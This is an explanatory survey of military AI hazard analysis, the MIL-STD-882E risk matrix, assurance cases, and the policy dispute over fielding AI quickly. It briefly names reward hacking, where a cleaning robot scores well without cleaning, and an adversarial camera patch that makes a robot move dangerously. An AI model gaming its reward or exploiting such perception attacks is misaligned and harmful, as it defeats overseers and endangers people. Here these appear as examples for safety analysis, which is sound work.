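# Hazard Analysis and Verification of Military AI Systems

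## Hazards, system safety and military AI

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a machine could cause unintended harm. It is part of system safety, the branch of engineering that finds such dangers early, reduces them, and has an official decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The US armed forces have long applied hazard analysis to aircraft, missiles and ammunition, and to the software inside them. They now also buy AI programs that detect vehicles in video, steer drones, or rank targets for a human to choose from. Many of these programs contain a learned component, whose behaviour developers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it out as rules. Engineers and officials disagree about how well hazard analysis works for such software, and how much checking the software needs before and after troops receive it.

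### The basic terms

The American vocabulary comes from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, an unplanned event causing death, injury, damage or loss. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes G-BOSS, a mobile US military surveillance station with daylight and infrared sensors, whose software uses machine learning to detect people and vehicles and follow them from frame to frame. Suppose, hypothetically, that a mortar crew fires on what such a station reports, and that its detector tends to label tractors as military trucks at dusk. That tendency is the hazard, and shells landing on a farmer would be the mishap. Killing the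 enemy soldiers the crew aimed at would not be a mishap, because the definition covers only unintentional harm.

A failure mode is a particular way in which part of a system, including the people in it, can fail. For example, the detector may mislabel a tractor, the video link may freeze on an old frame, or a tired operator may pass on every label without looking. Green, a Navy safety engineer giving his own views, lists wrong predictions as failures alongside operators trusting the system too much or ignoring it.

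Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what the people who need the system want from it (Kroll and Berzins, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2022). If a contract requires a detector to find nine out of ten trucks in daylight, verification is mostly counting. The detector could pass, but the requirement would still be wrong if the crew does most of its shooting at dusk. Machine-learning developers use "validation" differently, as does the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) when it describes datasets. In this usage, a validation set is data from the same population as the training data, used to tune the model. Good results on that set do not show that the detector will work at dusk.

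Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), in an article on AI that flies aircraft, also distinguishes two kinds of testing. Developmental testing shows that a system can operate in its intended missions, and operational testing shows that it does the job in a realistic environment, with uncertainty and unforeseen situations. In developmental testing of the surveillance station, engineers might replay recorded footage and drive known trucks past the camera. In operational testing, ordinary troops who are short of sleep would use the station on an exercise with dust and decoys.

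### Safety engineering and "AI safety"

AI researchers use the word "safety" in a related but different sense. Green illustrates it with one of their standard examples, an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Researchers ask whether the robot will cause damage while cleaning, get a high score without cleaning anything ("reward hacking"), take a disastrous action while it learns, or fail in a building unlike the one where it trained (distribution shift). These questions concern how a learning program behaves in general. A safety engineer instead starts with a particular mishap and works back through everything that could cause it, whether or not AI is involved.

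The two overlap, and both deal with distribution shift, but success in one does not guarantee success in the other. A language model that never produces abusive text would address one common laboratory concern but could still rank the wrong building first on a target list. Green passes on a lesson from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, that reliable software is not necessarily safe. The detector, for example, may meet its accuracy requirement and still endanger farmers if nobody has told the mortar crew what it gets wrong.

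### Eight steps and a matrix

The Department of Defense sets out the safety process in eight steps, though engineers may go back and forth between them:

1. Plan. The program manager, the official who answers for the project's cost, schedule and performance, agrees with the contractor how they will manage hazards, and they open a tracking log that both can read.
2. Identify the hazards in the hardware, the software, the human interfaces, the intended use and the environment, with techniques such as fault-tree analysis.
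3. Assess the severity and probability of each possible mishap.
4. Identify measures that could reduce the risk, and estimate how much each would help.
5. Choose measures and carry them out.
6. Verify that the measures are in place and validate that they work, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.
7. Have the proper authority accept the remaining risk before people, equipment or the environment meet the hazard.
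8. Manage the risk for the rest of the system's life. Mishap reports and feedback from users may reveal new hazards or change an old estimate, and then someone must accept the revised risk.

In the fourth step, engineers work down a ranked list of remedies. The best is to design out the hazard, which for the detector could mean not connecting it to the mortars. The remaining remedies, in order, are changes to the design, engineered features (such as a lock that blocks fire into a protected area), warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For the two worst grades of mishap, engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone. This matters for AI because people are often reassured that a human will check the output, but an instruction to check is a procedure and so belongs to the last group.

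Mishap severity has four categories. A Catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A Critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million. A Marginal mishap could cause lost working days, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less severe is Negligible. Because Catastrophic is the highest category, a mishap that could kill one person gets the same rating as one that could kill a hundred.

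Probability has six levels, from Frequent to Eliminated. The numbers attached to them come from an appendix that the standard offers only as guidance, and where no data exist engineers may rely on verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible". Each pair of severity and probability gives a risk level:

| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
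| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (cannot happen) | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

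A hazard that could kill keeps a risk rating of Medium or higher until someone removes it altogether. Training and warnings do not count as removal.

The matrix is less exact than it looks, because someone has to choose the denominator for the probability. The Department of Defense lets a program use the life of one item, the number of firings, flight hours or another measure if it documents its choice. Suppose the station's error kills someone once in 5,000 fire missions. Per mission, the probability is Remote and the risk is Serious. Over the life of a station that supports 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one such death is about 18%, which makes the probability Frequent and the risk from the same detector High.

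Acquisition instructions name the officials who may accept each level of risk, and a representative of the users must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The armed services may also get approval to use their own risk matrices, so the meaning of a rating such as "Medium" depends on the matrix used. For example, the U.S. Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, rates as Medium the risks that the standard rates as Serious, and a group or division director or commander can accept such risks.

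### The edition in force

The 2012 text remains in force with one amendment, Change 1 of 27 September 2023. The amendment resulted from a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to abort a strike after launch. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes: a definition of civilian harm, a mention of civilian-harm requirements among those a program must identify, and minor wording edits. The list does not mention AI. Green, speaking the following month, confirmed that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

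Air Force Materiel Command drafted a successor to MIL-STD-882E, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Green quotes the draft's cover letter, which called the existing guidance on these topics "woefully lacking". The draft included an unfinished scheme for grading how critical an AI function is. A joint working group then looked for a civilian standard to replace 882E. It considered 31, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that by October 2024 the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the current text, and that an 882F still had to be recommended and approved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) traces the standard back to July 1969 and lists Change 1 as the most current version, and the U.S. Air Force was still citing it in May 2026.

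The Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions and the data that let a computer do its work, a definition that includes the numbers inside a trained model. A program under contract to follow the standard must therefore look for hazards in a learned component as it would in any other. Engineers have no agreed method for doing this.

### The systems and the offices

Four kinds of system come up repeatedly. Target recognition software, such as the G-BOSS detector, finds and classifies objects in sensor data. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a further human decision. They have their own policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Decision-support systems recommend or rank options, and Green gives "engage or not to engage" as an example of their output. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca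 and Vega, 2024) lists AI tools for targeting among the ways engineers can help protect civilians. Language models, which generate text, are the newest of the four and have the least developed testing rules. The department excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from its manual on operational testing until procedures for them mature.

Several offices share responsibility for testing and approval. Contractors or government laboratories build the system, and a program manager runs the project. Under the manual as of December 2024, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for certain major programs and advises on others. Each service's operational test agency plans and runs the trials with real users, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation rules on exceptions for systems on an oversight list.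 The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on how to test AI. A "milestone decision authority" decides whether the program moves on.

The services' weapon safety specialists work together in a joint group that the Department of Defense chartered by instruction. Army equipment must also go through a process called materiel release before soldiers use it. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work by the Aviation and Missile Command's safety office to adapt its certification to AI.

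### Why learned software is different

AI poses a particular problem for hazard analysis and verification when it uses machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI that follows human-written rules as "just software", to which ordinary software testing applies.

Verification needs a specification, and for a learned component most of the specification is missing. To build a truck detector, for example, developers choose labelled pictures and a training objective, and the pictures stand in for a written definition of a truck. Kroll and Berzins ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" A program can still set external requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate, and test against those. But such a requirement only limits how often the detector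 may be wrong, and a hazard analysis also needs to know which objects it gets wrong, such as tractors.

In hand-written software, the code would contain a rule for telling tractors from trucks, and a reviewer could find the flaw in it. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model may have billions. The Department of Defense notes that these parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem the model is solving. Small changes in the input can also change the output.

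The complaint in the draft 882F's cover letter was that software hazard analysis had always assumed deterministic software, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. This seems slightly off target. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine, the Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "Learned AI", which is fixed and deterministic, from "Learning AI", which keeps changing in use. A detector of the first kind will usually give the same answer to the same picture, but nobody can say in advance how it will answer a new one. Training does introduce randomness because, as the Department of Defense warns, repeated runs on the same data can produce different models.

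That leaves testing, and no dataset covers every situation. Kroll and Berzins argue that performance in the field is "necessarily lower" than laboratory estimates. It usually is, but "necessarily" is too strong because a tester can assemble a test set harder than real use. Even under ideal conditions, showing that dangerous errors are rare takes many trials. If a detector makes no dangerous error in *n* independent trials that represent real use, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of such errors is below roughly 3/*n*. Placing a deadly error in the Improbable row would therefore take about three million trials without one, and a retrained model would need new trials. The same calculation applies to hand-written software, but engineers can also use its code as evidence.

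Kroll and Berzins do see a partial solution. Engineers can put limits on the learned component from outside and show that anything it does within those limits is safe, whatever it has learned. One example is a lock that prevents firing into a protected area, which engineers can check without understanding the detector. The lock still depends on someone mapping the protected area correctly and keeping the map up to date, and Kroll and Berzins warn that such assumptions are hard to validate and tend to change.

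## The case for rigorous safety analysis before fielding

Because learned components are hard to check, some researchers want the armed forces to demand more proof of safety before fielding them. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, propose holding military AI to risk limits like those for reactors and aircraft. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that every developer write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The proposals are compatible but differ on who decides how much risk is acceptable.

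### Risk tolerance and risk thresholds

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, take their main ideas from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power. Starr distinguished risk tolerance from a risk threshold. Tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person will put up with, so it depends on public values. A threshold is the level of exposure above which someone must act to reduce the risk and below which people may accept it. An engineer can test a design against a threshold but has no special authority to choose one. In Starr's view, technologists in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave the decision to others.

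Starr also thought the way people count harm matters. If they add up days of disability, one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. On what he called an individual scale, the single long disability is worse. He believed democracies mix the individual scale with one that measures harm to society as a whole, while autocracies and military organisations lean too far towards the societal scale. Khlaaf and West see that tendency in the argument that the United States must field AI quickly to stay ahead of China.

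In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death per 10,000 people per year. He chose this limit because it roughly matched the everyday risks people normally accept, and he wanted designers to aim well below it to allow for errors in their estimates.

The nuclear precedent is less clear than Khlaaf and West suggest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) reports that American regulators at first judged reactors safe without directly asking "how safe is safe enough?", and had no method for calculating the answer until 1975. The commission's advisers called for numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and the commission adopted a trial set in 1983. One goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1%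 to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents. Starr made his own proposal while working for the Electric Power Research Institute, and he relied heavily on the owners' financial interest in protecting their plants. Although the commission held workshops with public interest groups and invited public comment, industry helped to shape the numerical goals, which came after regulators had already judged reactors safe. The precedent is therefore weak evidence that a society settles its thresholds before it adopts a technology.

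Khlaaf and West cite safety integrity levels (SILs) to show how an engineer can use a threshold. SILs grade how reliably a protective function must work when needed. A function at SIL 1 may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it should act. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which allows failure in 0.001% to 0.01% of cases. Suppose a detector without a safeguard would send mortar shells into a protected area once in 100 fire missions, and officials will accept this once in 200,000. A lock that blocks such fire must then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed, or 0.05%, which is within SIL 3.

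Khlaaf and West want the armed forces to keep their existing standards and thresholds, and cite MIL-STD-882 as a standard that defines acceptable risk. But its current risk matrix mostly determines who must sign off on a risk, even a High one, so a program could follow the standard and still field a system whose risk exceeds any ceiling like Starr's.

### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean borrowing terms from safety engineering and redefining them. In computer security, for example, "red-teaming" is a staged attack that tests how well an organisation detects and responds to intruders. AI developers use the word for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and West say the proper equivalent would be stress-testing, in which engineers look for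 failures at the edges of a system's intended use.

Khlaaf and West object most to how AI laboratories use the term "safety case". Traditionally, a safety case is an assurance case showing that a particular system, in a defined environment, meets a safety target set beforehand. The version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework that they cite reverses this order by basing a robustness target on a safety case. They also criticise laboratories for neither giving a number nor defining a catastrophe when promising to show that models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". An official approving a targeting tool might see the words "safety case" and assume that the developer has done the work expected for an aircraft.

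Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for a generic vehicle. For the same reason, Khlaaf and West consider a language model's score on general benchmarks, such as puzzles, weak evidence that it can help choose targets. They criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI, for evaluating broad capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice.

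Part of this dispute arises because laboratory safety work and safety engineering have different purposes. In April 2025, Khlaaf and West wrote that much of the laboratories' concern about what general models might do is speculative, but their technical argument holds even if that concern is justified. They also claim that talk of an arms race serves to loosen safety limits. This claim about motive is harder to establish, and the sources they cite for it are largely opinion articles and press coverage.

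### How an assurance case works

Kapusta and colleagues come from the Pentagon's AI office, the MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They think existing safety, security and test processes can be insufficient for AI, partly because separate teams run them. In one of their examples, a security team looks for familiar software weaknesses in a robot while a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by putting a specially designed patch in front of its camera, so the robot passes both reviews with this flaw.

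An assurance case is meant to combine all of this into one argument. Under the framework, every case has the same top-level claim, which is that the system, when used within its defined scope, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life cycle. Developers break this claim into sub-claims that evidence can support. They describe the system, its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and write down the claims and how reviewers will judge them. They then test, fix problems and test again until the responsible people accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when new risks appear.

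Bloomfield, Fletcher, Khlaaf and colleagues (2021) at the consultancy Adelard wrote safety case templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the British Ministry of Defence. They divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. They also ask developers to record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater only weakens the support for it.

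A fragment of a case for the hypothetical truck detector might look like this:

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Version 4 of the detector, used in daylight on open farmland within 3 km of the camera, helps the mortar crew find military trucks without unacceptable risk to farm workers. |
| Definition of "unacceptable" | More than 1 farm vehicle in 1,000 reported as a military truck. A named official outside the project chose this limit. |
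| Sub-claim 1 | In those conditions the detector stays within the limit. |
| Evidence for 1 | In 3,000 independent trial passes by farm vehicles, it reported none as a truck. |
| Argument for 1 | The trial used the vehicle types, distances and dust levels found in the area of use. |
| Sub-claim 2 | The station sends the crew no labels after sunset. |
| Evidence for 2 | Engineers inspected the cut-off and tested it at dusk on 20 evenings. |
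| Undercutting defeater | All the tractors in the trial were new, and local farmers weld steel plates to old ones. |

The defeater means that the trial no longer supports the claim that the detector is safe on the farmland, though it does not show that the detector is unsafe. The developers must run trials with plated tractors, narrow the top-level claim, or persuade a reviewer that the plates make no difference. A real case would also need sub-claims about the crew, the data link and the enemy.

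The wording of the top-level claim determines what the evidence has to cover. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the model version, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system, and the criteria for acceptable risk. It also cautions against pooling evidence carelessly. If 2,000 of the trial passes came from a simulator that drew every tractor from the same three models, they would be much weaker evidence than 2,000 independent passes.

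Bloomfield and colleagues base their idea of "acceptably safe" on British defence policy, including the standard Def Stan 00-056. The developer must meet all the safety requirements well enough for the responsible officials to sign them off. Typically this includes showing that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". This is stricter than a threshold alone, at least on paper, because a developer who has already met the limit of 1 in 1,000 would still have to add a warning light if it reduced the risk further at a reasonable cost.

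### Who sets the limit

The two camps have much in common, as Khlaaf's part in the British templates shows. Khlaaf and West defend traditional safety cases, and Kapusta and colleagues take their definition of risk from MIL-STD-882E. Both camps want evidence about a particular system in a particular use.

Kapusta and colleagues disagree with Khlaaf and West about who should decide what is unacceptable. Kapusta and colleagues prescribe no acceptable level of risk or performance. They leave the developer, with guidance from its own organisation, to set the criteria by which officials and users express their confidence. For Khlaaf and West, this would leave a public decision about how many deaths to tolerate with the people building and buying the system. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on tolerances first, and accept that this could take years or decades.

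Kapusta and colleagues also hope to make fielding faster. They expect developers to save time by reusing one set of evidence for several reviews, and suggest a shared database of common AI hazards. Khlaaf and West regard the pressure for speed as the main reason standards are slipping. A program that must decide this year cannot wait decades for the public to agree on a limit, but it could at least publish the limit it used and say who chose it. The framework would allow this, although security classification would often prevent it.

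### Can a decision-support tool have a threshold?

A reactor accident can kill people directly, while a decision-support system only makes recommendations, so how many people die depends on human review as well as the system's own error rate. Suppose a tool nominates 10,000 targets a year and 2% of them are civilian objects. If reviewers catch 90% of the 200 errors, 20 get through. If they are rushed and catch half, 100 get through.

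A program can still work backwards from a threshold to a limit on the tool's error rate. Suppose each uncaught error kills one resident of a district of 200,000 people, where Starr's ceiling would allow 20 deaths a year. A cautious program could assume that the reviewers catch nothing, since human review is among the weakest safety measures, and require the tool to be wrong in no more than 20 of its 10,000 nominations, or 1 in 500. If commanders doubled the number of nominations, the limit would have to fall to 1 in 1,000. The limit therefore applies to a tool used in a certain way and at a certain rate.

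Starr's figure may also be wrong for war. He based it on risks people accept in ordinary life, and he wanted the neighbours of a power plant to receive compensating benefits. Civilians near a military target have not accepted the risk and may receive no benefit in return. Khlaaf and West do not propose a figure for military AI. They say governments must first decide who is owed safety and under which body of law, since human rights law and the law of armed conflict differ.

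Risk is also hard to measure when an enemy can change his behaviour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. An army that learns how a detector works may move its supplies in farm trailers, and the error rate from last year's trial would then be a poor guide to the detector's accuracy.

Good safety criteria were hard to find even for nuclear reactors. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon, Nelson and colleagues, 1985) found many of the proposed criteria comprehensive and practicable, but few fully satisfied its other standards, which included clarity, defensibility and recognition of uncertainty. For learned components, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that engineers may also struggle to turn a model's confidence scores and trial results into a probability of failure.

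The commission responded to such doubts by saying that it wanted its numbers to aid professional judgement without replacing it. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly recommend that developers define an acceptable level as clearly as they can and justify any shortfall. That seems the right use of a threshold here, because an official who overrides a limit of 1 in 500 has to explain why, whereas nobody can tell whether an official has overridden a limit defined only as "acceptable".

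### Can an assurance case persuade without proving anything?

A safety case can look complete even though no one has examined its most important step. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how this happens when a developer has claims and evidence but no sound argument that results from the test conditions apply in the field. In the truck example, the developer could delete the row about vehicle types and dust, and the case would still look convincing to a busy reader.

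It is easy to rely too much on good test results for learned components, because those results may not carry over to new conditions. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) lists many newer techniques that could supply better evidence for a safety case, but adds that no framework exists for judging how thorough or effective these techniques are.

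Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. By that definition, a system can be assured even if its reviewers should not have been persuaded. The framework requires "grounds" for their confidence, but the developer also sets up the criteria for review, so much depends on the reviewers' skill and independence.

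Khlaaf and West acknowledge an older criticism that people who write safety cases look for evidence that they are right. They reply that defeaters dealt with this long ago. I would say only that defeaters give doubts a place in the safety case; somebody still has to think of those doubts and want to write them down.

Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops to identify doubts, with attendees from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany. A program office with a deadline has less reason to search for doubts. There is also no settled way to combine them, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe the calculation of confidence as "very much a research topic".

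An assurance case is still better than a pile of test reports. Either can persuade without proving anything, but with a written argument a critic can see which step to attack. In the truck detector's case, a critic can raise the farmers' steel plates as an objection only because the developers had to state why their trial resembled the farmland.

### Comparing AI with people

Khlaaf and West reject average human performance, a benchmark some people propose for AI, as a measure of acceptable risk in defence. They say that Starr and other writers on risk made no such comparison because human labour could not replace a reactor. They also distinguish how well a system does its job from the harm it causes in the process, and treat only the harm as a matter of safety. AI also fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so an average can mislead.

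The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. Nuclear regulators had no human to compare with a reactor, but they could compare it with other power sources, such as coal. In 1983, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that nuclear power's risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of "viable competing technologies". For a truck detector, the competing technology is a soldier with binoculars. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise includes comparative arguments among the types that developers use in AI safety cases.

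The comparison with soldiers still matters when harm is assessed separately from performance, because soldiers also cause harm when they misidentify things. Suppose observers mistake 1 farm vehicle in 100 for a military truck and the detector mistakes 1 in 300. Over 3,000 farm vehicles, the observers would make 30 such mistakes and the detector 10. Rejecting the detector because it missed a fixed threshold would expose farmers to 20 more mistakes.

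Khlaaf and West's point about different failures is much stronger. The observers' 30 mistakes would probably be scattered, because people get tired at different times and confuse different things. The detector's 10 might all involve one make of tractor, which only one village uses. The average risk would then fall, but the risk to that village would rise sharply. Starr's individual scale was supposed to catch this kind of harm. If 100 stations ran the same software, it could also repeat the mistake at all of them before anyone noticed.

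A fair test of a decision-support system compares a crew using it with the same crew working without it, in the same light and under the same pressure. Scoring the detector alone would not show whether the tool changes how carefully the crew looks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 safety goals compared the risk from nuclear plants with the risk from competing technologies, and separately limited the risk to people living near a plant. A military program could likewise require both that the crew make fewer dangerous mistakes with the tool and that no village's risk exceed a fixed limit.

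## The case for fielding quickly and correcting in use

Khlaaf and West treat pressure for speed as a threat to safety. The Pentagon's current leaders think waiting is more dangerous, and would rather give troops AI early and fix its faults as they appear.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this view in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is what the Department of Defense now calls itself. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He does not estimate either risk.

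He directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the military can deploy the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of public release. The ability to deploy this quickly becomes a primary criterion for buying models. He does not order every unit to switch to the new models.

Hegseth also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that slow fielding. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him calling such barriers "operational risks". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must run a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board appears able to waive hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E, because that is a departmental standard. The same Under Secretary approves some programs' test strategies, so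 one office can now both require tests and waive them.

Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to prove the approach. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, including for the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Each project had six months to give its users a first demonstration. Hegseth ordered metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but none specifically for errors or civilian harm.

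### The presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended the policy to the intelligence agencies in June. President Trump gave those agencies and the military 120 days to update their procurement so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. He wants to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. He also ordered standard test methods within 120 days, an AI test range if Congress pays for it, and a revision of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

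In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds that the memorandum continues more of President Biden's policy than it changes, but he questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the parts about responsible use.

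### Delay also costs lives

The best evidence for this argument comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Military Times' *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026) reports Senate testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command. On the first day, his staff realised that Iranian defences threatened their aircraft and used AI tools to turn Top Secret intelligence into a Secret-level version that crews could receive. The new tool took two or three seconds to get such a warning to a cockpit or a drone's ground station, compared with the 20 to 30 minutes people needed.

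Conley said he had data showing that the tool saved "a lot of aircraft", but the report gives no number. Many of the aircraft at risk were Reaper drones, which carry no crew, so saving an aircraft did not always save a life. Still, if the tool had been held back for months of testing, it could not have helped any crew that needed its warning during that time.

Whether a test justifies the delay depends on how long it takes and how likely it is to find a fault. Take the earlier example, in which observers would mistake 30 of 3,000 farm vehicles for military trucks and the detector only 10, and suppose that those 3,000 pass in a year. Six months of testing would then result in 10 mistakes that the detector would have avoided. But the detector may be worse than its developer believes. If it mistakes 1 vehicle in 30, and users need six months to notice, fielding it early leads to 35 more mistakes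 than the observers would have made. On these figures, fielding at once is better only if the chance of such a bad detector is below about 22%. If a two-week test could find the fault, the chance would have to be below about 2%. The argument for fielding quickly is therefore a strong objection to long tests but hardly applies to short ones.

### Adversaries will not wait

Hegseth calls military AI a race, and Trump writes that competitors use it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In these documents, neither offers evidence about rival programs.

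A better version of the argument starts from Hegseth's wish to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Once an enemy starts hiding supplies in farm trailers, updating the detector quickly is itself a safety measure. This is a good reason to build a fast update process but a weaker reason to skip checks within it, since a hurried update may also fail against the new trick.

In August 2026, War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, published a critique of the Pentagon's policy. The critique argues that the advantage in the race goes to the military that integrates AI most broadly, which may not be the one that fields the newest model first.

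### Field use reveals faults that test ranges miss

Test designers can only stage the situations they think of. Hegseth wants to give operators AI and collect their feedback "within days not years". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) gives the example of Task Force 59, which the Navy set up in 2021. The task force deployed commercial unmanned boats whose AI flags unusual activity at sea, and greatly shortened the time between finding a need and meeting it.

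Defenders of speed also point to Ukraine, where drone makers keep changing their designs as Russian jamming changes. This is real evidence for learning in the field, but it comes from a case where failures are easy to notice. A drone that loses its signal fails in front of its operator, and a boat's false alarm makes somebody look again, but a crew that hits the wrong building may see the explosion it expected and record a success. Ukrainian experience also offers some support for caution. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that an American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

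### Software is quick to correct

A developer can send out new software overnight, while a flaw in an aircraft's wing may ground the fleet for months. The Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway, established in 2020, already lets programs build, test and release software in short cycles. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI program through the pathway's planning rules. They found a workable basis for frequent releases and AI testing, but weak or missing direction on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance drifts. A program office could therefore be able to release a correction quickly but have no agreed rule for deciding when one is needed.

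Correcting a learned component is also harder than correcting a line of code. Retraining a detector on more tractors may change how it labels ambulances, so testers have to repeat their trials. If each new version needed 3,000 clean trials, as the truck detector did, a program that replaced its model every 30 days would have to run 100 trials a day.

### Heavy process favours old systems

Before software can run on a military network, an official must issue an authorization to operate, which certifies that the software is secure enough. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, finds that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The Army may need a separate assessment for each setting in which it uses the same program. If the Air Force certifies an AI that predicts engine failures, the Navy need not even read the evidence before testing a version for ships.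 Meanwhile, the old system keeps running with its faults because it is already authorized.

Congress has been slow too. It gave the department until June 2027 to produce a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Companies will release many new models before then.

These delays are the most convincing part of the case for speed, but they mostly concern network security and duplicated paperwork. They do not show that hazard analysis takes too long. Courtney also doubts that the Barrier Removal Board is the right remedy, because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise. He would prefer a standing process for one service to accept a model that another has certified.

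### The Iran campaign's figures

War on the Rocks accepts that the Pentagon needed to clear away old barriers. It mainly objects that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now fields so quickly, and has even cut its operational test office. It cites Epic Fury to show the stakes. American forces in that operation used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds on one map, marks possible targets and suggests weapons to strike them. According to the critique, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

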